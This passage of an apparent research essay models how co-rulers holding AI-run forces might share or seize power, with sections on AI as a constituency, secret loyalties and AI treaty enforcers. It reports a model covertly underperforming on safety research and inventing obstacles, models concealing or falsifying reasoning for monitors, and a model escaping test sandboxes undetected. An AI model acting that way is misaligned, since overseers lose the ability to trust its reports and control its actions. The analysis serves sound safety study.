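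*Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) tests this more directly, using parliamentary votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each British MP wanted to enfranchise. Elites were divided. Other things being equal, Liberals favoured an electorate more than 50 percentage points larger than Conservatives did from the 1840s to the 1910s. But in both parties, MPs for seats with highly unequal earnings wanted an electorate 10 to 20 points smaller than MPs for seats with highly equal earnings did. The First World War seems to have persuaded reluctant Conservatives to accept votes for all men, arguably because it made excluding them more damaging.

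These results challenge the earlier theories. Basu and colleagues find that concerns about inequality explain the conflict over the vote better than a contest between economic sectors does. They also think better public services and safer property were results of the wider vote, not reasons for it. Their findings are discouraging when applied to rulers armed with machines, because inequality would be extreme and a government that needed neither soldiers nor workers would lose almost nothing by excluding people.

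### Votes for people outside the group

In the basic junta model, rulers with powers of 3, 4 and 5 leave one another alone. Ruler 3 won't help 4 expel 5, because 4 would then expel 3. This result assumes that an expelled ruler loses all his power. He might instead lose only his share of the spoils and keep his votes, as a party that loses an election keeps its seats in parliament.

Rulers 3 and 4 have 7 of the 12 votes, so they can shut out Ruler 5. Ruler 4 would then need more than 6 votes to remove Ruler 3, and he has only 4. Ruler 5 would vote to protect Ruler 3, because he has a better chance of returning to power while two men share it than under a single ruler. Ruler 3 can therefore join the plot without fear of being removed, and his share rises from 25% to 43%. Ruler 4 would not want to replace him with Ruler 5, since Ruler 4's share is 57% with Ruler 3 and would be only 44% with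 Ruler 5.

Giving an outsider a voice therefore protects the weaker insider and leaves the strongest worse off. The protection is less secure if the rulers can haggle over shares instead of dividing the spoils according to power. Ruler 4 could then offer 5 a fifth of everything to help remove 3, and 3 could make 5 a better offer. The bidding might never end, but a ruler who was voted out would lose only his income and could always join the next majority.

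Ordinary people could have a similar effect. Suppose that expelled rulers lose everything, as in the basic model, but the population has some votes and always uses them to defend whichever ruler the others want to expel. Suppose also that the rulers foresee this and that the machines enforce the result of the vote.

| Votes held by the population | Rulers who remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 4 and 5 |
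| 1 | 3 and 4 |
| 2 or 3 | 3 and 5 |
| 4 or 5 | 4 and 5 |
| 6 or more | 3, 4 and 5 |

A single vote from the population makes up the difference between 3 and 4, so 3 no longer has to fear 4 and the two can expel 5. A little outside influence breaks up a group that mutual fear had held together. The population can prevent every expulsion only if it has at least 6 votes, or a third of the new total. Real voters would not always defend the ruler in danger, and they might well prefer to see him go. The calculation also doesn't explain why the rulers would let the machines count anyone else's votes.

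### Supporters who can bring a leader down

One possible reason is that a ruler may gain by creating a body that can stop him. Myerson showed this for leaders who need people to fight for them. In his model, challengers arrive at random, and a leader needs the help of captains to win each battle, so he promises them a regular income. Once he has won, he is tempted not to pay them.

In one numerical example, the ruler receives 90 in each period, a challenger appears every five periods on average, and every rival has 30 captains. Matching that force means paying 30 captains 2.5 each, or 75 in total. If the leader stopped paying after a victory, he could expect to keep the whole 90 until the next challenger defeated him, which is worth 360 to him, while keeping his promises is worth at most about 109. The captains can work this out, so a leader whose court can only complain and refuse to fight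 next time recruits nobody. If his court can depose him at once, the captains can believe his promises, and he can recruit all 30.

A ruler whose soldiers are machines doesn't need to promise them an income, so he loses this reason to accept limits on his power. Adding equals to the group is also expensive. Myerson considers an oligarchy in which every supporter gets an equal share, and finds that its members prefer to keep it small. In the same example, they would settle on 18 instead of 30. If challengers came less often than once in twenty periods, the equilibrium size would fall to zero. A secure group of equals would therefore have very little reason to admit anyone.

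But co-rulers may still need one another's help, and in that case the argument holds. Suppose ruler 4 gives up half a unit of his force to an independent body that will defend either 3 or 4 if the other attacks. He would then have 3.5 units against 3 plus the body's half unit, so he could not expel 3. Because of this, ruler 3 can safely help him expel 5, and 4's share rises from 33% to 54%, even after what he gave up.

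The body's force has to come from the ruler with 4 units. If the ruler with 3 gave it half a unit, he and the body together would still have only 3 against 4. Neither ruler must be able to buy the body's members, so citizens with no hope of ruling might be suitable. But the rulers would be creating a guard to protect themselves from each other, and it would have no duty to anyone else.

### Why anyone would court people without power

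Most of the historical examples share a weakness as evidence, because each faction courted people who already had something it could use. The Athenians could fight, German peasants could elect a parliament, and Britain needed its men in the trenches. If machines did all the work and all the fighting, a losing ruler would gain nothing from the support of a billion people who could neither feed nor defend him, and would do better to approach another co-ruler.

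Popular support could still matter if the machines' rules referred to it. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which robot soldiers are trained to obey both the law and the head of state. If the law defined the head of state as the winner of an election, a ruler who won one would have a claim to the robots' obedience that his rivals lacked. That claim would lose its value as soon as somebody could rewrite the rules, so the rulers would probably fight first over the power to rewrite them.

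Rulers might also agree in advance to give outsiders a casting vote. Two equally strong co-rulers who can't agree need a way to break the tie, and each may prefer a public vote to a coin toss if he thinks he would win it. Three rulers might accept a public vote because any of them could later be in the minority. Such an agreement is easiest to reach before anyone knows who is ahead, and a ruler who later loses a vote will want to get out of it.

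A ruler may care about other people even if he does not need their help, and he might think they have a right to govern themselves. In a rich enough world, a ruler who cared only a little could still give them a great deal. But this depends on who the rulers are, and a kind ruler can give people comfort without giving them any power over him.

One exception is a ruler who expects to lose everything, because he has less reason to avoid risks that a secure ruler would refuse. He might publish the group's secrets or release the software that runs its machines. He could share the software without losing it, as he could not with soldiers. This could turn powerless outsiders into useful allies, or at least into a serious problem for his rivals. The outsiders would need factories and computers to use the software, and the other rulers could try to deny them both. This is conjecture, and a ruler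 this desperate might prefer to surrender on good terms.

Outsiders who did regain a voice would have trouble keeping it. Fearon and Francois (2026) model transitions to democracy led by the old elite, with Myanmar as their main case. The elite fears that fair elections would push it aside, and constitutional vetoes alone don't protect it enough. So in practice it keeps control of sources of income that the new government can't seize by changing the law. Democracy may become secure later, as the army's threat of a coup declines. A ruler who readmitted the public would probably keep his machines for the same reason, and the threat from the machines might never decline.

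### AI systems as a constituency

AI systems might be the outsiders most worth courting. If they worked better for rulers who treated them well, they would be a real constituency, and a losing ruler could try to win them over from his rivals.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems some legal rights, though for a different reason. They consider AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. If such systems have no rights, people can switch them off or change them at will, so each side has a reason to attack first. Both would prefer peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it, which is a commitment problem. They propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Each side would then gain from continuing to trade and lose those gains by attacking.

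The proposal relies on courts that AI systems can trust. A ruling group with no court above it would have trouble providing them, and a ruler who offered rights to his rivals' AI systems would have to explain why he would honour those rights after winning. His rivals would treat the offer as an attempt to steal their army, and might respond by controlling their systems more strictly or making them a better offer.

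Evidence that current AI systems withhold effort is recent. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without disclosing it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. It grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

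A co-ruler would have reason to worry about a workforce that does over a third less of some kinds of work without telling him. But the report doesn't show that the model wanted anything in return, or that better treatment would have changed its behaviour. The figures come from one company's models on coding tasks, so they can't show whether such a model would take sides between two people who both claimed its obedience. To bargain with a ruler, a constituency has to tell him what it wants and what it will do if he refuses. Hidden underperformance communicates neither, and a ruler who discovered it would probably retrain the system.

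## Whether unequal access to AI would undo agreements

A division of power lasts only while it roughly matches what each ruler could get by fighting. If one co-ruler obtained better AI than the rest, the division would no longer match, and the others might foresee this. Powell, who traces war to large and rapid power shifts, gives an exact test for when a ruler who expects to weaken should fight at once, even though both sides would prefer a peace they could rely on.

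### When a weakening ruler should fight

Suppose A and B share output worth 1 a year. Each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, so all the years together are worth 10. A fight would permanently destroy a tenth of the output and give the winner the rest. At even odds, fighting now is worth 4.5 to each.

Now suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise to *q* next year and stay there. From then on A could expect 0.9*q* a year from fighting, so he will not accept less, and B can get at most 1 − 0.9*q* a year. Output from next year on is worth 9 today, so B's share of it is worth at most 9 − 8.1*q*. The most A can add is all of this year's output, which brings B's total to 10 − 8.1*q*. If *q* is above about 68%, this total is less than the 4.5 that B can expect from fighting now.

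In Powell's more general version of the condition, bargaining fails if power shifts in one step by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be shared minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Here the surplus is 10 − 4.5 − 4.5 = 1. In today's terms, A's value from fighting grows from 4.5 to 8.1*q*, and the gain exceeds 1 once *q* passes the same 68%.

That figure assumes that B keeps everything saved by avoiding a war, even after A has overtaken him. In Fearon's 1995 model, the rising side sets the terms and leaves the other only what he could get by fighting. B would then receive 0.9(1 − *q*) a year, his total would be at most 9.1 − 8.1*q*, and he should fight once *q* passes about 57%. If A's odds were to rise to 60%, for instance, B would get at most 4.24 from peace and 4.5 from a fight. A would promise him more in later years, but would have no reason to keep that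 promise once he was stronger.

A faster shift makes this worse, because A can compensate B only with what there is to share before the shift. If A's odds rose within a month instead of a year, he could offer only a month's output, and the two thresholds would fall to about 62% and 51%. But if A gained five percentage points a year, he could go from even odds to 90% in eight years without ever giving B a reason to fight, whoever set the terms.

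B fights because he and A agree about what is coming, and no one in these examples is mistaken or keeping secrets. A monitoring system that gave every ruler an accurate forecast could therefore make a war start sooner.

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doubts that the Germans' fear alone caused the war, since they at first hoped that Russia would back down, though the fear made them more willing to risk it.

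### Bargaining over the sources of power

In those examples A grows stronger whatever the two agree. A co-ruler could also grow stronger through the agreement itself, if it gave him more of the chips that run AI. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this problem using territory. In each period A demands a division of the territory, B accepts it or fights, and A's chance of winning a fight depends on how much he held in the period before.

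If the odds change smoothly with holdings, war never happens in this model, because A takes a little at a time and never enough to make B fight. Suppose that A's chance of winning equals his share, that B would lose as much from a war as one year's whole output, and that years count as before. Starting from an even split, A takes another 1% of the total every year, so B has nothing after fifty years.

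The outcome depends on how much each gain adds to A's odds. If the odds move half as fast as holdings, the two settle at 70% for A and 30% for B from almost any starting point. If the odds move twice as fast as holdings, B is gone in 26 years. At that rate, though, if A had started with less than 40%, he would have kept giving ground until he had almost nothing. One ruler may disappear without a fight even if both act sensibly at every step.

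War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in the odds of victory. Fearon's example is land on the far side of a river or mountain range. Powell found that if fighting destroys a fixed share of the benefits, only a fairly large jump makes war certain. If fighting destroys a tenth of the benefits and the rulers are very patient, the jump would have to be about eleven percentage points. He considered jumps of that size less plausible than small ones.

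Concessions that can't be made in small steps may be more plausible with AI. Rulers can divide computing power chip by chip, much as they divide land, but they can't usefully divide a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Half of the file is useless, and a complete copy gives its holder everything the model can do. The holder also can't convincingly give the weights back, since he may have kept another copy. In one respect weights are easier to bargain over than land, because a ruler who hands over a copy keeps his own. This comparison is conjecture, because the two bargaining models it draws on were not about AI.

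### Who could hold what

Co-rulers who all used the same AI system could still have very unequal control of it.

| What a ruler might hold | What it would let him do | What the others could see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model wherever he had enough chips | Very little, since a copy is only a large file |
| Computing power | Run more copies and train new models | Buildings and power lines, but not the work inside |
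| Secret methods | Get a stronger model from the same chips | Nothing until he used the result |
| Operator's rights, meaning permission to instruct, monitor or alter a shared system | Read the others' requests or change the system's rules | A record of changes, unless he also controlled the record |

Chips are the easiest of these to count, but their number may be a poor measure of a rival's strength. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

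Computing power also affects how quickly a ruler could find better methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 times research computing raised to the power 0.45. Doubling the computing power with the same researchers would make progress about 37% faster. But if the researchers were AI systems, more chips would also mean more researchers. A ruler with twice as many chips as his rivals might then have twice as much of both inputs and progress twice as fast.

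Secret methods are the hardest to see from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how closely companies guard them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR wrote that, even with its access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. AP (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

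Companies also have models that the public has never used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and gave no measure of "far more powerful". But a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and outsiders learned of some of its abilities only when it produced that result. A co-ruler would have much more reason than a company to keep such a result quiet.

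### How quickly a lead could become decisive

AI is improving fast enough for a short lead to matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If companies' unreleased models are as far ahead as Mills's sources say, the published figures understate what the best models can do.

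The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

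Doubling an AI system's time horizon doesn't double anyone's chance of winning a fight, which would also depend on robots, factories, and who struck first. Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

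It can still illustrate how little time the others might have. In the junta of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest can expel both of the others once his power exceeds 7, so it has to grow by a factor of 1.4, or about half a doubling. If his power grew as fast as METR's time horizons and his rivals' power stayed the same, that would take less than two months.

His rivals' power would probably grow too, so the outcome depends on how much faster his grows. If they doubled their power every 3.6 months and he doubled his every 3 months, he would outweigh them after about nine months. The weaker rulers would need longer. If their rivals' power did not grow, ruler 4 would have to double his power and ruler 3 triple his before either could act alone.

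The strongest would want to hide his growth until it was complete, because the others might expel him first if they saw it coming. Sharing the growth would be safer for everyone. If he grew by half and helped the others do the same, their powers would be 4.5, 6 and 7.5, and the strongest still could not outweigh the other two. Fearon similarly argued that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this can save it from attack. He interprets the old European custom of compensating rivals for a neighbour's gains as an example.

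### Secret loyalties

A ruler who took part in training a model could also gain power without acquiring new machines, by giving the model a secret loyalty to himself. The loyalty might affect the model's behavior only in circumstances he had chosen, such as a fight among the rulers. Testers would miss it unless they happened to create those circumstances. If the model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

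A machine that changes sides counts twice, because one ruler loses it and another gains it. In the junta whose members hold 3, 4 and 5 units, the strongest could act alone if slightly more than 1 of his rivals' 7 units secretly obeyed him. Controlling about a seventh of their forces would help him as much as increasing his own by 40%, without changing anyone's known holdings.

If machines could have secret loyalties, each ruler could only guess at the others' power, and those guesses would affect what rulers did even if every machine were in fact loyal to its owner. In the earlier example, ruler 3 would help expel ruler 5 only if ruler 4 then let ruler 3 stay for more than about 17 years. If ruler 3 thinks there is a 10% chance each year that ruler 5 will use secret loyalties to take everything, ruler 3's current place in the group is worth much less to him, and he would help expel ruler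 5 if he could then stay for a little over four years.

An innocent ruler would have trouble ending the suspicion that the other rulers' AI systems were secretly loyal to him. He could let them inspect his own systems, but any hidden loyalty would be in theirs, and failing to find it there wouldn't prove it was absent.

Secret loyalties could also make two rulers both confident of winning. If A put his chance of winning at 65% and B put his own at 60%, a fight that destroyed a tenth of the output would look worth 58.5% of the original output to A and 54% to B. These shares add up to more than 100%, so there would be no bargaining range.

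A model's loyalty to one person would be harder to detect if the model could hide its reasoning. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning entirely or write a misleading account of it to satisfy monitors. Nothing in the report suggests that any of these models is loyal to one person.

### Whether the shifts could stay small

Unequal access upsets agreements only if it changes the odds quickly or by a lot. Rulers could try to prevent this by giving everyone the same models and roughly equal computing power. This would leave more room for error, because the strongest ruler would need a larger gain to outweigh the others. If three rulers had powers of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest would have to grow 1.4 times to outweigh the other two combined, so a secret improvement of 50% would let him act alone. If their powers were 3.9, 4 and 4.1, he would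 have to grow about 1.9 times, and the same improvement would not be enough.

Leads might also close because rivals can steal a method, rediscover it or infer it from what a model does. If secrets reached all three rulers within a few weeks, the strongest might never get the half-doubling he needs. Progress could also slow, for example if the rulers ran out of chips or easy discoveries, and a slow enough shift would leave time for compensation. But rulers would have to plan for the fastest progress they thought possible, and METR's figures give them little reason to expect slow progress.

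There is some evidence that rivals will share sensitive measurements. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. He proposed that each laboratory commit not to cross certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own record, and observed that laboratories rarely share such data. But loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, such as skill at writing code, so a co-ruler could report his loss honestly and still have an undisclosed lead. Unlike co-rulers, both companies also have customers, staff and governments to reassure.

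Sharing AI advances is least attractive to the ruler who is ahead. He might prefer to share if he expected the others to attack, but he might not if he could keep his lead secret for two months. Powell and Fearon describe this problem, and it recurs with every new advance. An agreement to keep the rulers' access to AI equal would need some way to punish a ruler who withheld an advance.

Staying level by racing would also be expensive, and Powell describes how such expense can lead to war even without a power shift. A side that must keep spending heavily to deter the other may prefer to attack and end the expense. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship.

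Suppose again that A and B share output equally and that a fight would destroy a tenth of it. Fighting would give each an even chance of winning the remaining 0.9, worth 0.45 a year, and the winner would no longer need to arm against anyone. Sharing gives each 0.5, minus whatever he spends on keeping up with the other. If each had to spend more than 0.05 a year, a tenth of his share, both would do better to fight, even with equal access to AI and odds that never changed.

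## Whether AI systems could enforce agreements between rulers

Two rulers who spend heavily to keep up with each other would both gain by agreeing to stop. But whoever disarms first is at the mercy of the other, a problem states have faced for centuries. *Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 blog post that its author labels speculative, argues that AI could solve it. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a declining power attacks a rising one before being overtaken. The trap is named after the Greek historian who thought that Sparta's fear of a growing Athens had made their war inevitable. The post credits the idea that AI could end such traps to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher.

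### The case for an enforcer

People inside a state can rely on contracts because they know the state will punish whoever breaks them. Rivals have occasionally built such a power over themselves. The American states gave a new federal government control of armed force, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty so that common rules would hold. But rival great powers have never trusted a world body with enough weapons to bind them all. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that they might trust an AI system because, unlike any human institution, it could come with strong guarantees that it would follow one set of rules indefinitely.

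The rulers' own AI systems would work out the terms. They could train a new system together, inspect each other's weights, and keep the new system's weights in joint custody so that no ruler could alter it alone. Each ruler would hear the case for the deal from systems he already trusted to run his forces and economy. The rulers would then hand over their weapons to the new system, which would detect and punish cheating. A ruler could safely show it secrets he would never show his rivals, such as his true strength. This would deal with hidden information as well as weak promises.

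Disarmament would also let rulers settle a dispute by lot, since the loser could not go back to fighting without weapons. Even rulers with directly opposed aims could then avoid a war. The post describes one possible exception, rulers who want their rivals to suffer for its own sake, but calls it contrived.

The rulers could start by banning one kind of weapon and then extend the ban. According to the post, small agreements would probably grow quickly into a nearly complete one, because rulers who all accept a division would rather make it permanent than leave it open to challenge. The result would be a single holder of force with no rivals and no natural lifespan. It would serve whoever held power at the time of the deal, and the post warns that leaders whose AI systems were loyal to them personally could use it to take everything from everyone else.

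*AGI and Lock-in* describes an earlier version of the idea, a long-lived institution whose agenda could be as narrow as enforcing a ban on certain weapons. The founders could test its AI systems in many simulated crises, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and build them so that supervisors could read their reasoning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought people could probably learn to build such systems given enough time and effort.

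*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a superintelligent system that would only keep the peace. It would watch the world closely enough to spot an invasion or a bioterrorist attack, and would stop anyone from building a rival to it. The proposal accepts that a great power might demand an exception before joining, such as one that would let China invade Taiwan. Co-rulers would probably get one another's consent in the same way, by granting exceptions that harm people who have no say in the agreement.

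### Machines that refuse to break a treaty

Rulers might not need to pool their weapons to enforce an agreement. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes that states build AI agents that follow their owners' instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If the rulers had a treaty against attacking one another, Ruler 5's robots would obey all his orders except an order to attack the other rulers. There would be no central arsenal for anyone to seize.

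The article is about states, and it starts from three weaknesses of ordinary treaties on AI. Checking that a rival is complying may require monitoring him so closely that his secrets are exposed. A country that promises to share the benefits of AI may stop once it no longer needs the others' goodwill. A state or its AI systems may also look for loopholes. Treaty-following agents could help with all three, since they would keep to the treaty even if their owner later wanted to break it. An inspector might only have to check how an agent was built, not every order it received.

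Someone still has to interpret the treaty. The article considers having the agents apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard international rules for reading treaties, or giving each treaty its own rules and a body to judge disputes. A related essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, suggests that two rival countries leading in AI could use such a treaty to agree not to race and to split the economic gains.

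The scheme binds only machines built to follow the treaty. A ruler with a hidden factory could build robots that don't follow it and attack neighbours whose robots do. The treaty would have to permit self-defence, and the defenders' machines would have to decide correctly, within seconds, who had started the fight.

### How much checking would be enough

A ruler could sabotage the jointly trained enforcer by planting a secret loyalty in it. Reading the weights would not by itself reveal how the system would behave, and every tool for checking it would need checking too. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts these points but argues that verification only has to be good enough, because hiding something on a large scale is difficult and a settlement may be so much better than the alternative that the rulers would accept some risk.

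How much risk rulers should accept from an AI enforcer depends on how much a fight would destroy. Suppose a fight between two equal rulers would destroy a tenth of what they are contesting and leave the rest to the winner, so each expects 0.45 from fighting. A settlement would give each 0.5, but the enforcer might secretly serve the other ruler, who would then take everything. The settlement is still the better choice if the chance of this is below 10%. Cautious rulers who valued a share at its square root would accept a chance of nearly a third.

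Inspections could bring the risk down to that level. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has tampered with the enforcer, and an inspector detects tampering 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One clean inspection should lower the ruler's estimate to about 17%, and a second by an equally reliable, independent inspector should lower it to about 4%. Rulers can therefore stop checking well before they are certain, provided that the inspectors are independent. Two copies of the same AI system would tend to miss the same things, so the second inspection would add almost nothing.

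Anni Leskelä of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between future AI systems, is more doubtful. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers an arbitrator that several AI systems build together to verify one another's promises. Because the systems are about equally capable, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased the arbitrator. But the arbitrator would have to be far more capable than any of them, and would have to keep growing as they grew, using their resources. Even a large advantage may not be enough. For example, after years of effort, people still mostly don't understand how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* work together. A system could also set up a trap somewhere else before making itself perfectly transparent.

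In theory, some AI systems might not need an arbitrator. Programs that can read one another's code could follow the rule "cooperate if your code is identical to mine, and otherwise don't", and neither side would gain by submitting a different program. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extended this idea to parties with private information. In their example, a country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn where to attack it, so it keeps them out and a war follows. A program that reveals the secret only to programs committed not to exploit it would remove the problem. They proved that such programs can support any efficient deal that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. They also say that current systems have no such abilities. Their proof considers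 only parties who cheat alone, so it does not show that the programs would deter two who cheat together.

### What monitors can see at present

Before rulers gave an AI enforcer weapons, they would need to be able to tell what it was doing and whether it was working as intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models before their release, calls the degree to which people can do this a system's monitorability (*Technical primer*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

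Overseers often read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but models increasingly manage without writing any. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

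The testers also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a system can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

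Monitoring AI systems will probably keep getting harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though its two measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. UK AISI notes that developers typically use one frontier AI system to monitor another, so they already need a way to check the monitor. However, in an informal comment on the institute's May report about oversight, Taylor wrote that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things.

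The testers instructed these models to evade the monitor, and a saboteur would train an enforcer to do the same. But rulers who built an enforcer together could record every step of its training, and they might choose a simpler system that was easier to understand. That system might be unable to enforce the agreement against a ruler who kept a more capable one.

### Building it in time

Because AI can shift power between rulers within months, one of them might win before the others had finished building an AI system to enforce agreements. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that designing, verifying and learning to trust such a system could all be slow, but argues that a ruler who sees a rival approaching a decisive lead has strong reason to negotiate, or to threaten, while he still can. It also suggests that the task may not need superhuman AI, since a very large number of trustworthy human-level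 systems might be enough. A reader who commented on the post asked why rising stakes wouldn't make the fear of losing intolerable and lead to war. The post doesn't settle whether rulers could reach an agreement before one of them gained a decisive lead.

The ruler in the lead also has to want a deal. By Altman's account, for example, Musk refused a binding limit on his control of OpenAI even though courts could have enforced it.

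Gradual agreements have a danger of their own, because a weak enforcer can make it safe for a ruler to join a plot. Suppose that the junta whose rulers have 3, 4 and 5 units of force gives an enforcer a tenth of each ruler's forces and instructs it to defend anyone whom the others try to expel. The rulers keep 2.7, 3.6 and 4.5 units, and the enforcer has 1.2. Rulers 3 and 4 together have 6.3, more than the 5.7 of ruler 5 and the enforcer, so they can expel ruler 5. If ruler 5's machines are then out of action, ruler 4 cannot go on to expel ruler 3, because 3.6 is less than 2.7 plus 1.2. Ruler 3 had stayed out of the plot for fear of being expelled next, and the weak enforcer removes that fear, as a population with only a few votes does.

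By the same arithmetic, the enforcer can't protect everyone until each ruler has handed over a third of his forces. A weak enforcer is worse for ruler 5 than no enforcer. The rulers could avoid this problem by having the enforcer leave the weapons it receives unused until it holds a third of the total.

### Where to draw the lines and who may move them

Limits on conflict often depend on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous stopping places that each side expects the other to notice. Two people who must name the same positive number without talking will usually both say 1. Armies have similarly stopped at rivers and shorelines, and held back from using nuclear weapons. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that a war between people and AI systems would lack such points. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory that people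 could offer to spare in return for the AI systems sparing theirs. He gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With those payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

His argument applies to co-rulers only by analogy. They would all be human and know the same conventions, but their AI systems would have few natural stopping places, and nothing like a river marks the point at which improving a model becomes a breach of the peace. An enforcer could set an arbitrary line, such as a cap on the size of a training run, and punish anyone who crossed it. But the line would go out of date whenever someone found a way to train a stronger model with less computing power, so the rulers would need a procedure for moving it.

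Whoever controls the procedure for amending the rules could undo the agreement. If a majority of votes, weighted by power, can amend the rules, two rulers with 3 and 4 votes can abolish the share of a third with 5 votes without fighting. If every ruler must consent, the third ruler is safe, but any ruler can block a necessary repair and demand payment for his vote. If nobody can amend the rules, mistakes in the original version can't be corrected.

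*AGI and Lock-in* mentions that an institution could resist every influence except the decisions of certain people. Rulers could design one to require unanimity for changes to their shares and a majority for changes to technical limits. They would then argue about which changes were technical, since a lower cap on training runs hurts whoever has the most chips. Those who appoint the treaty's interpreters would also have some of the power to amend it.

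### Promises that work as threats

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Suppose again that two rulers, A and B, would both prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a fight. If A could irrevocably instruct his machines to attack unless he received at least 0.69, B would do best to give in. If B had already irrevocably instructed his machines to attack if A received more than 0.51, A would have to give in. If both gave these instructions at the same time, they would fight a war that neither wanted, even though each knew exactly what the other could accept.

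Leskelä thinks that AI systems might find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats. Proving an intention usually requires the other side to examine the evidence, and the target of a threat can refuse. Crude automatic devices are an exception because their threats are simple enough to believe without studying anyone's intentions. The Soviet Union, for example, apparently built a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation on sensor readings alone. Such devices suit destruction better than trade because they can't represent the terms of a complicated contract. They can also go wrong, and odd weather has set off false alarms in nuclear warning systems.

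Leskelä suggests that the founders of an arbitrator could ban its use for extortion, which would be in the interest of most of them. The ban would not stop a ruler from secretly building his own crude device, so the rulers would have to search for such devices as carefully as for hidden weapons.

### Two rulers who can bind themselves

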